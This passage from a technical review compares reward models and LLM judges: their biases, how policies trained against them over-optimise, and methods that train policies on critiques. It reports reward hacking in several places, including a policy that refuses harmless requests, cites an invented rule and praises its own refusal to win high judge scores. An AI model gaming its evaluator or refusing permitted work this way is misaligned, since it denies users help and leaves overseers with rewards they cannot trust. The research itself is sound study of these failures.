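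This is weak evidence about critiques. The three generative models are general-purpose chat models that write an explanation before giving a verdict, and none was trained as a critic. Their prompt included an instruction to ignore length, formatting and language, which could not be given to the scalar models. The verdict is also usually settled by the time the explanation is written, so the probability of the final "A" or "B" is probably close to 0 or 1, which makes the drops more variable and shrinks the effect size. Zang and colleagues say their method is less suited to judges that only pick a winner.

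Two of the changes are also hard to interpret. The formal definition applies each change to both answers in a pair, and if both get longer, the test doesn't show whether a model prefers the longer one. Replacing key words with synonyms is risky when a single word can separate the right answer from the wrong one, as in the Schrödinger example. Zang and colleagues find little loss of confidence in mathematics and code, but many of these models perform close to chance there, so their confidence couldn't fall much.

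### Order bias, the cost of comparing two answers

Order bias affects only pairwise judges, so scalar models, CLoud and Critic-RM don't have it.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It is right in both orders on 70 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and changes its verdict on the remaining 20. On each of those 20 it is right once and wrong once, so its mean accuracy is 70 + 20/2 = 80%, though it is right in both orders on only 70% of pairs. In general, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders is its mean accuracy minus half the share that flip. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first on most of the 20 flipped pairs, it has an order bias, but if it picks the first on about half of them and the second on the rest, it may just be inconsistent.

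In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps by switching it on and off in Qwen3-4B. They drew 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, made one change at a time, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

| Change | Verdicts unchanged, no reasoning | Verdicts unchanged, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
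| Worse answer padded | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| "90% of people" said to prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Author named as Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Author given a social identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Reasoning makes the judge more consistent in every row. When the order of the answers is swapped, most of the improvement comes from the reasoning category, where consistency rises from 76.4% to 96.4%. Consistency on ordinary chat stays at 95.3%.

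Higher accuracy explains much of this. With reasoning, the judge gets 96.1% of the pairs in the reasoning category right, up from 77.1% without it. A judge that is wrong 3.9% of the time across both orders can flip on at most 7.8% of pairs, because each flip includes one wrong verdict. High accuracy therefore limits how often the judge can flip, whether or not it has become less sensitive to order itself. Reasoning still makes the judge more reliable in practice. On Chat Hard, it raises mean accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% and, by the formula above, the reliable share from about 47% to about 69%.

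The experiment doesn't measure how often the judge changes its verdict when given the same prompt twice. Both modes sample their output at random, so part of the improvement could be a fall in random inconsistency. The padding result is also ambiguous, since a judge counts as inconsistent even when it drops a wrong verdict because padding has made the worse answer long-winded.

### Verdict-only and explaining judges in 2026

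Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, remove this random component. They send each original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change between the two runs. If a fake citation changes 15 of 100 verdicts and repetition changes 9, the excess is 6.

Lukassen and colleagues compared eight typed decision models with seven language-model judges on more than 13,000 altered prompts. A typed decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer in a single pass, so it works like a verdict-only model. The language models wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Two of them date from 2024 and five from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They call a judge biased in a test if the excess is above 5 verdicts in 100, allowing for sampling error.

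All eight typed decision models have an order bias, with an excess of up to 24. The excess is at most 6 for the 2026 language models, which isn't enough to count as bias, but it is 37 and 21 for the two older language models. Five of the eight typed decision models also favor an answer when told that most people prefer it, and none of the 2026 language models does.

Length has the opposite pattern. All five language models from 2026 mark the better answer down when it is padded, but only three typed decision models do. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older judges, rewards padding. Newer judges that write explanations have therefore overcorrected for the old preference for length. Part of this penalty may be justified, because the two answers in each pair are equally correct and differ mainly in clarity, which padding can reduce.

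Explaining first doesn't protect against bias from tone or fake citations either. When the better answer has an emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful), a typical typed decision model's accuracy falls from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models are biased in this test too. As with padding, an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, so the effect isn't due to tone alone. Both kinds of judge also penalize invented citations. The typical typed decision model's accuracy rises from 66% to 81% when the worse answer has a fake citation, and falls to 41% when the better answer has one. This bias would look like skill on a benchmark that puts citations only on worse answers.

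The two kinds of judge are closer when averaged over all the tests than on the order tests alone. The median typed decision model has an excess of about 11.5, and the median 2026 language model has an excess of 9.7. Both tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. We would expect this if explanations often rationalise a first impression, but it would also happen if some of the altered answers were worse than the originals.

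Qwen3.8-27B, which explains before giving its verdict, has an excess of 6 when told that most people prefer the other answer. Two typed decision models built on it, which give no explanation, have excesses of 26 and 27. They were also trained differently and return their verdicts in a different way, so the missing explanation is only one possible cause of the gap.

### What the usual remedies achieve

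Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers isn't enough to prevent order bias. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in every prompt, and all eight typed decision models still had the bias.

Shuffling the answers prevents order bias from favouring one source, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. The judge in the worked example still has a mean accuracy of 80%. Judging each pair in both orders and accepting only verdicts that agree gives 70 right verdicts out of 80, or 87.5%. This requires twice as many judgements and leaves 20 of the 100 pairs without a verdict.

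Averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives a verdict on nearly every pair. If a judge puts the chance that A is better at 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average is 0.65 and A wins. Each answer appears once in each position, so the order bias cancels out. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, averaging changed the accuracy of typed decision models by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Averaging also doubles their cost, but before that doubling, a 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much as a typed decision model.

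Length and style bias have no equally simple remedy. Some scalar models score correctness and verbosity separately, so a developer can ignore the verbosity score. *RM-Bench* plotted these scores for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and found that the correctness score separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Improving the training data has worked better, at least for Skywork's Llama model.

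### Self-preference, and the balance for each bias

Self-preference is the least tested of these biases. Naming a famous model as the author sways three of the eight typed decision models and none of the 2026 language models. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, reasoning makes the judge slightly steadier against such labels overall, but slightly less steady on Chat Hard (83.7% with reasoning, 85.7% without). These tests change only the name on an answer. Lukassen and colleagues left out true self-preference because typed decision models write no answers. A scalar model writes none either, but it is built from a language model that can, and it may favour text from that model's family. Testing this would require answers of equal quality from several families, scored by a scalar, a verdict-only and a critique-based model built from the same language model.

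The best evidence of a reduction is for order bias, although pairwise judging introduced that bias and scalar models never had it. Reasoning also makes verdicts steadier when the worse answer is padded, but the newest judges that write explanations have a new bias against long answers. Emotional tone and fake citations still sway judges, whether or not they write explanations.

The evidence on formatting is mixed. Critic-RM, PaTaRM and Ye and colleagues' models all had some advantage over plain scalar models, but none was compared with a model that gives a verdict without writing anything else. Wu and colleagues' fast mode works this way and is almost free of style bias, so the other models' gains may not come from their critiques.

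## What happens when the reward model trains a policy

Most of the experiments so far measured how well reward models judge answers that already exist. Best-of-N selection, where CLoud gained less than two points, comes closer to training but leaves the policy unchanged. During training, the policy adapts to the reward model, so it starts to produce answers unlike those in any test set and more of whatever the reward model overrates.

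### Why accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead

Suppose a policy can give 100 answers to a prompt. The reward model ranks 99 of them correctly but gives its highest score to the worst one, because that answer ends with a statement that every claim is correct. The 100 answers form 4,950 pairs, and the reward model is wrong only on the 99 pairs that include the worst answer. Its static accuracy is therefore 98%, but training will push the policy towards the worst answer.

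This problem is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes how optimisation can concentrate on answers whose predicted reward is much too high, even when the reward model is accurate on average. The usual sign is that the reward keeps rising while the policy's answers get worse by an independent measure.

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that the benchmark's scores helped only to identify bad reward models. Reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced about equally good policies. Policies performed significantly worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy.

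### Reasoning and verdict-only judges in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether judges that reason before giving a verdict train better policies than judges that don't. The test used creative writing, where no program can check an answer.

The researchers first trained a reference judge, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, to stand in for human readers. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. The reference judge picks the better story without reasoning and agrees with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. The researchers then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

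The verdict-only judges learned to imitate the labels. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, an algorithm that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Their rewards depended only on the final verdict. At every model size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the verdict-only judges did.

Each small judge then trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the researchers discarded the pair. Otherwise they updated the policy with direct preference optimisation, whose loss for a pair is

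loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × margin)))

The margin measures how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred story and away from the other one. If training makes the preferred story twice as likely and the other story half as likely, the margin is log 4 = 1.39. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy near the starting policy.

A wrong verdict reverses the sign of the margin. Raychev and colleagues show that this changes the update by β times the gradient of the margin. That gradient differs from pair to pair, so some errors do much more damage than others, and two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions.

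Every ten training steps, the reference judge compared the policy's stories with other stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. These come from a Bradley-Terry model with a different scale:

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

The table compares the highest rating a policy reached with each kind of judge. The win rates follow from the formula.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with verdict-only judge, in Elo | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
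|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The verdict-only judges are less accurate on fixed pairs, but they train the better policy in seven of the eight settings. The interval for the Elo difference excludes zero in five of the eight. Their policies lead by an average of 126 Elo (a 67% win rate), but two large gaps account for much of that. Without those two, the average lead is 73 Elo (a 60% win rate).

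Policies trained by reasoning judges also decline more after their peak, losing 130 Elo on average by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by verdict-only judges. A developer without a reference judge may not notice that the peak has passed. If training runs to the end, the average lead of the verdict-only judges grows to about 196 Elo, or a win rate of 76%.

One run clearly shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, a 4B policy's rating from its own 4B reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. With a reasoning judge of the same size, an 8B policy peaked after about 130 steps, while the two smallest policies peaked near the end. More capable policies may find a judge's errors sooner, which would explain this pattern.

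Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% static accuracy trained a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. Both versions use the same method and output format, so the result is direct evidence that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy, though it comes from a single series of runs.

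Doubling the judge's size matters about as much as whether it reasons. Each run is scored by the average of its five best Elo ratings. In a curve fitted to all sixteen runs, doubling the judge's size is associated with a gain of 136 Elo for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Verdict-only judges lead reasoning judges by 107 Elo and need far less computation.

### Reasons for caution

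The verdict-only judges learned by imitating labels, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference in results. Training a verdict-only judge with GRPO would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method. The reverse test, training a reasoning judge by imitation, is harder to run well because a 4B judge that imitated Qwen3-32B's reasoning reached only 64.7% static accuracy, against 83.2% with GRPO. Raychev and colleagues also hypothesize that the reasoning judges may have learned wrong reasons for right verdicts, which could fail on new kinds of stories.

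The reference judge may favour the verdict-only judges because it is a verdict-only Qwen3 model trained by imitation, like the judges that did better. If those judges make the same mistakes as the reference judge, a policy trained with them can exploit those mistakes and still get high ratings from it.

A check with a second judge suggests that this is a serious problem. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, compared stories from the best 4B policies in two of the settings, one with 4B judges and one with 14B judges. It preferred the policy trained by the verdict-only judge in 17 of 40 comparisons with 4B judges and 25 of 40 with 14B judges. Overall, it preferred that policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5% (95% interval 42 to 63%).

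Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and it does leave open which policy is better. But it also conflicts with the size of the reference judge's preference. The Elo gaps in these two settings imply about 27 and 33 wins out of 40, or 75% overall, which is well above the interval. Much of the verdict-only lead therefore seems to depend on which judge is used. The second judge is not neutral either, since it is another Qwen3 model that gives verdicts without reasoning, and it saw each pair in only one order.

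A policy could also get high ratings while writing repetitive stories. With a 4B policy and 4B judges, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line. Human readers might penalize this more than a judge that is given two stories at a time, but no people rated the stories.

The intervals in the table probably understate the uncertainty because they account only for chance in the stored comparisons. Each setting had one training run per kind of judge, and ratings could change a lot within a run. For example, between steps 450 and 460 of one test, one policy's rating fell from 577 to 501 while another's rose from 414 to 542. Picking the highest of about 47 ratings favors lucky evaluations, although the five-rating average reduces this problem.

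None of the judges has a scoring layer, so the experiment tests the effect of reasoning before a verdict. It doesn't show whether a scalar model would have trained a better or worse policy than either kind of judge.

### The opposite result with a different reference judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that reasoning judges did better. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges on its scores, then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions.

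The verdict-only judges learned to imitate the scores. The main reasoning judges learned to imitate both the scores and the reference judge's reasoning, and then trained with GRPO. Other reasoning judges trained only with GRPO, as in the creative-writing experiment. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

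| Judge | Agreement with reference judge | Policy's score from reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict-only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, verdict-only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stays low |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stays low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rises to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rises to a high level |

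Static agreement again failed to predict the outcome. The 14B verdict-only judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the 4B reasoning judge in the fifth row did, but policies trained with it exploited it. Larger verdict-only judges only delayed the exploitation, and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't prevent it. Giving a verdict-only judge criteria that the reference judge wrote for each prompt raised its agreement to the highest in the table, but didn't stop the exploitation.

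The high scores in the bottom two rows went to bad answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained by the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule against it, and praised its own refusal. The reference judge gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers added warnings to its instructions.

The trick also worked on another judge. On the creative-writing part of ArenaHard V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 89.6% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the much stronger Gemini 2.5. The reasoning judges thus helped the policy score well with the reference judge, but its output was useless to a person who wanted an essay.

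The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, the judges that did best had learned to reproduce the reference judge's whole output, which was a bare verdict in one experiment and reasoning with a score in the other. Reasoning judges trained only with GRPO did badly in both. A plausible explanation is that imitation makes a judge share more of the reference judge's preferences and errors, so a policy that learns to score well with one also scores well with the other. To test this, researchers could have both reference judges rate all the policies, and have people read a sample of the outputs.

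### Turning verdicts into rewards

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, compared scalar and generative reward models built on the same 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Both kinds learned from the 40,500 preference labels in HelpSteer3, and the generative ones also learned from the annotators' written reasons. The generative models were much more accurate than the scalar ones on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but their advantage nearly disappeared when each kind was used to train a policy.

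The way a verdict becomes a reward may explain this. GRPO needs a number for each sampled answer, while the generative model compares two answers. In the usual method, the model compares the sampled answer with a reference answer from the same policy, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to the token "A", which stands for the sampled answer. Written reasoning tends to push this probability close to 0 or 1. In a related model that scored one answer at a time, Wang and colleagues found that 88.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

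Suppose the policy samples eight answers, and five get a reward of 0.99 while three get 0.01. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The five winners each get +0.77 and the three losers −1.29, so the policy gets no information about which of the five was best. If all eight beat the reference answer, their rewards might differ only in the third decimal place, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation would turn these meaningless differences into full-sized updates.

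RRC, short for ranking-based reward construction, uses only the verdicts and ignores their probabilities. In its first version, the reward model compares every pair among the eight sampled answers, and each answer's reward is 0.1 times its number of wins. The best answer can get 0.7, the next 0.6, and so on. If the comparisons contradict one another, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, RRC searches for a consistent ranking that overrules as few verdicts as possible.

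The second version compares each sampled answer with eight fixed answers, called anchors, that a reference policy wrote before training. Because the anchors don't change, the standard stays the same as the policy improves. The table gives the results with 8B reward models and a Llama-3.1-8B policy that reasons before it answers:

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard V2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training time |
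|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar model's score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Verdict probability, no reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 | – |
| Wins among sampled answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
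| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |

With verdict probabilities, the reasoning model beats the scalar model on two benchmarks and loses on three. With rankings, it wins on all five. Voting over several judgments per comparison raises the anchor version's scores by up to 1.9 points. The first three benchmarks use language models as judges, so a policy could do well on them by exploiting a judge. The gain on MATH-500 is stronger evidence because its answers are right or wrong. The anchor version solves 29 more of the 500 problems than the scalar model does (5.8 percentage points). On MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge, the anchor version only avoids the drop in score that the scalar model causes.

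Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judgments as RRC uses, with 3B reward models, it reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 by majority vote and 30.1 by averaging probabilities. The two versions of RRC reached 36.4 and 35.8. The anchor version needs more comparisons than the paper's description suggests. With eight answers and eight anchors, it needs 64 per prompt, while comparing the sampled answers with one another needs 28. Training with anchors was still faster.

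The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. Removing the reasoning should make the probabilities less extreme, but it changes the AlpacaEval 2 score by less than a point with 8B reward models. The verdicts may also become less accurate, which would hide the benefit. Extreme probabilities also can't explain the results in creative writing, because Raychev and colleagues trained directly on verdicts.

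A scalar model can also rank eight answers by sorting its scores, and developers could reward each answer by its rank or by the number of anchors it beats. Wang and colleagues didn't try this, so some of the gain may come from using ranks rather than from using a generative model. They also didn't combine rankings with a verdict-only model, a test that would show how much the written reasoning contributes.

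### Comparisons in applied work

*UniCreative* and *Echo-N1* both favour generative reward models for training policies, although neither isolates the effect of the written critique. *UniCreative* (2026) claims that its creative-writing judge is more robust against reward hacking because it writes criteria for each prompt before comparing two answers. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that a policy for empathetic conversation trained stably with a generative reward model but severely exploited WorldPM, a scalar model. However, the generative model was made for empathetic conversation and WorldPM for human preferences in general, so the difference in training data could also explain the result.

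*SHE* (Jiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, provides a small quantitative comparison. It trained a policy to grade how well a product matches a search query. The policy reasons in five steps, from interpreting the query to choosing a grade. A 13-billion-parameter generative reward model explains whether each step is correct, then gives a verdict on it.

The metric was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each grade so that rare grades count as much as common ones. Macro F1 was 77.04 after training without a reward model, 77.31 with a scalar model and 77.66 with the generative model. The gains over training without a reward model were 0.27 and 0.62 points.

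The generative model's lead over the scalar one is 0.35 points on about 13,000 examples. Plain accuracy at this level would have a standard error of about 0.37 points on that many examples, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Jiao and colleagues also don't say whether the two reward models had the same base and training data. They say the generative model's explanations help developers find out why a step got a low score, whereas the scalar model's numbers do not.

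## Training in which the policy reads the critique

The judges in the previous section wrote explanations, but the policies learned only from a number, a winner or a rank. None of these signals would identify the two errors in this answer: "About eight minutes, because the Sun is 15 million kilometres away and light travels 30,000 kilometres a second." The time and the division are right, but the distance and the speed are each a tenth of the true value.

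A scalar model might give this answer a score of −1.5. A critique-based model might first write "the distance and the speed are both ten times too low" and then give the same −1.5. Either way, the policy gets only the number. GRPO applies the score's distance from the group average, called the advantage, to every word:

update = advantage × sum over all words of the gradient of log P(word)

A negative advantage therefore lowers the probability of "about eight minutes" along with that of the two wrong figures. The policy can still learn which words were wrong, because over many samples, answers with the right speed will tend to score higher. If the policy could use the critique, it might need far fewer samples.

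### How the text can reach the policy

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method called imitation learning from language feedback. A person writes feedback on an answer, and a language model uses it to revise the answer. Another language model checks whether the revision incorporates the feedback. The policy then learns to produce the revisions that pass this check through ordinary next-token training.

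Later methods bring revisions into reinforcement learning, turn comments into rewards for particular passages, or train the policy to predict the critique.

| Method | What the policy learns from | Does it show where the error is? | Does it show what to write instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | A number per answer | No | No |
| Critique, then score or verdict | A number or a winner | No | No |
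| Comments turned into passage rewards | A number per word | Yes | No |
| Imitating revisions | A better answer | Indirectly | Yes |
| Revisions in reinforcement learning | First answers and revisions, with a number for each | Indirectly | Yes |
| Predicting the critique | The words of the critique | Yes | Sometimes |

Critic-RM's critiques helped a smaller model correct its answers, but that model's weights stayed the same, so it would make the same mistakes on the next prompt. The methods in the bottom four rows update the policy's weights, and the policy then has to answer without a critique.

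### Critique-GRPO, step by step

A policy trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong rewards learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. This weakness motivated *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that a policy built on Qwen2.5-7B-Base still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training problems after reinforcement learning.

Their method gives the policy a second chance on such problems. Take a mathematics problem with seven wrong answers:

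1. A critic, GPT-4o in the main experiments, writes a critique of each answer.
2. The policy reads the problem, its own wrong answer and the critique, and writes a revision.
3. The researchers score the revisions and keep one, a correct one if there is any. (Seven first answers to one revision worked best.) With a reward of 1 for the revision and 0 for the rest, the group average is 1/8. The revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each first answer gets −0.125.
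4. The update makes the revision more likely as an answer to the problem alone, without the critique or the failed attempt in the input.

A further adjustment, called policy shaping, favours words in the revision that the policy would rarely have written by itself. For a word with probability p, the training objective uses p / (p + 0.1). Its gradient with respect to the word's log-probability is about two and a half times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.9.

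### How much of the gain comes from the text

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions in which the critique was a fixed sentence. One version used only "The generated solution is incorrect", which gives no more information than a reward of 0. Another also included the correct final answer. The figures are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
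|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| Dr.GRPO, a refined version | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, with the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, full critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Training with full critiques beats Dr.GRPO by 4.4 and 3.8 points. The "incorrect" version beats it by 2.0 and 1.6 points, so a good part of the gain comes from making second attempts and training on them. The detailed text adds the remaining 2.5 and 2.2 points. Comparing full critiques with the "incorrect" version is also fairer than comparing them with plain GRPO, because all versions of Critique-GRPO follow the same sampling procedure, while plain GRPO makes no second attempts.

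In a separate ablation, the critique text seems to contribute less. Adding one random critique-guided revision raises Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average by only 0.6 points, from 42.7%. Choosing better revisions adds 0.7 points, and policy shaping adds 3.1. But shaping acts only on revisions, so its benefit depends on their quality. The "incorrect" version, which lacks such detailed guidance, reaches only 44.6%.

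The averages also depend heavily on two small tests, AMC 2023 with 40 questions and AIME 2024 with 30. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, full critiques raise the score compared with Dr.GRPO from 40.0% to 62.5% on AMC 2023 and from 13.3% to 20.0% on AIME 2024. These eleven additional correct answers account for over four-fifths of the average gain. On the other six tests, the mean gain is 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B.

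Training with critiques took 315 GPU-hours on Qwen3-8B, compared with 296 without them. In the other comparison, it took 245 instead of 240. These figures count only the hardware that trained the policy, not the computation GPT-4o needed to write critiques of several hundred words, so the methods weren't compared at equal total compute.

### Did the critiques give away the answer?

A critique can help by explaining an error or by supplying the solution. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the critique of the policy's answer to a geometry problem does both. It goes through the policy's steps, outlines the correct method and ends with the correct result, 7/25. A policy that revises its answer after reading this critique has been given something close to a worked solution, even though the researchers used no expert demonstrations.

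There is some evidence that the final answer alone isn't what helps. On problems that the trained Qwen2.5 policy kept failing, full critiques led to at least one correct revision for 55%, compared with 7% for telling the policy that it was wrong and 7% for giving it the correct answer. The last figure is odd because a rule checked only whether the final answer matched, so the policy could have passed by copying the answer it was given. It almost never did, so this control is weak evidence about what happens when a full critique contains the answer. A better test would remove the result and the outline of the method from the critiques, leaving only the errors they identify.

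There is better evidence that the critic doesn't have to be a stronger model. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with critiques it wrote itself, practically the same as with GPT-4o's. The Qwen2.5 policy did slightly better with critiques from a seven-billion-parameter model trained to write them (48.0%) than with GPT-4o's (47.1%). The critiques therefore do more than pass on the knowledge of a much larger model. More detail isn't always better, since lengthening GPT-4o's critiques from about 700 to 2,100 tokens lowered the average to 46.0%. Training became unstable when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the conclusions, so the policy does respond to what the critiques contain.

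### Training on second attempts, or on the critique itself

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two related methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using critiques from the much larger Qwen3-235B.

The first, self-distillation, resembles Critique-GRPO. The policy answers, reads a critique and tries again, and is trained to make the second attempt more likely as its first answer. Song and colleagues use a different baseline, though, subtracting the average reward of the first attempts from the reward of each second attempt. Suppose one of eight first attempts is right and, after critiques, all eight second attempts are. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, whereas subtracting the second attempts' own average would give zero.

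The second method, feedback modelling, adds a loss for predicting the critique of each answer, word by word. The policy learns to recognise what is wrong with its answers without having to imitate a revision, and this changes the same weights it uses to write them.

All the results below are for first attempts without a critique. The two writing tests have a ten-point scale.

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with a critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
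|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO problems | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath problems | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The second column of results shows that reading critiques during training isn't enough to improve the policy's first attempts much on most tests. This is because the policy is rewarded for both attempts and can do well by relying on the critique.

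The gains on puzzles are very large, but puzzles are a favourable case. The untrained policy solves only 5.8% of the Knights and Knaves problems, so the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.942^8, or 62%. When they all fail, numerical rewards provide no learning signal. The test puzzles also resemble the training puzzles. In mathematics, where the policy starts at 37.6%, the two methods beat the better GRPO version by 2.0 to 5.8 points.

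To separate the effect of the critique's text from that of the extra attempt, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence telling the policy only whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500. This agrees with the comparison in *Critique-GRPO*, which used a different policy and critic. But replacing the critiques also removes any hints at the solution, and a model with 235 billion parameters can give an eight-billion-parameter policy very good hints. None of the methods in the main comparison trains the policy on the larger model's own solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether critiques pass on that model's knowledge better than its solutions would.

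Language models assigned the writing scores, so those scores need more caution. Feedback Descent, a rival method that revises text without changing the policy's weights, raised the LitBench score from 4.20 to 8.25 but lowered the WritingBench score from 5.71 to 5.30. A high LitBench score may therefore partly reflect features that its judge scores highly.

Feedback modelling bears on the open question of whether CLoud's critiques are useful mainly as training text. In feedback modelling, critiques clearly help as training text, since the policy improves without writing or reading one when it answers. But this result is for policies, and a reward model might not benefit in the same way.

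### Rewards for single passages

In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the policy learns where the errors are without reading the critique. A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on examples by GPT-4o, writes a critique and then lists the good and poor passages of the answer. Each word in a good passage gets a reward of +1, each word in a poor one gets −1, and the rest get 0. In the answer about sunlight, "15 million" and "30,000" would get −1, and "about eight minutes" could get +1. PPO then trains the policy with these rewards.

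Song and colleagues object that this reduces the text to numerical signals like those in ordinary reinforcement learning. That is a fair description, because the policy never learns that the speed was ten times too low, but it does learn that the speed was the problem, which a single score can't convey.

Text2Grad did better than ordinary PPO in all three areas that Wang and colleagues tested. ROUGE-L measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. The code column shows the average share of problems solved across four benchmarks.

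| Training | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Code | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with one score per answer | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4 |
| Imitation learning from language feedback | 0.259 | 62.3% | 30.1 |
| Passage rewards, annotated without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7 |

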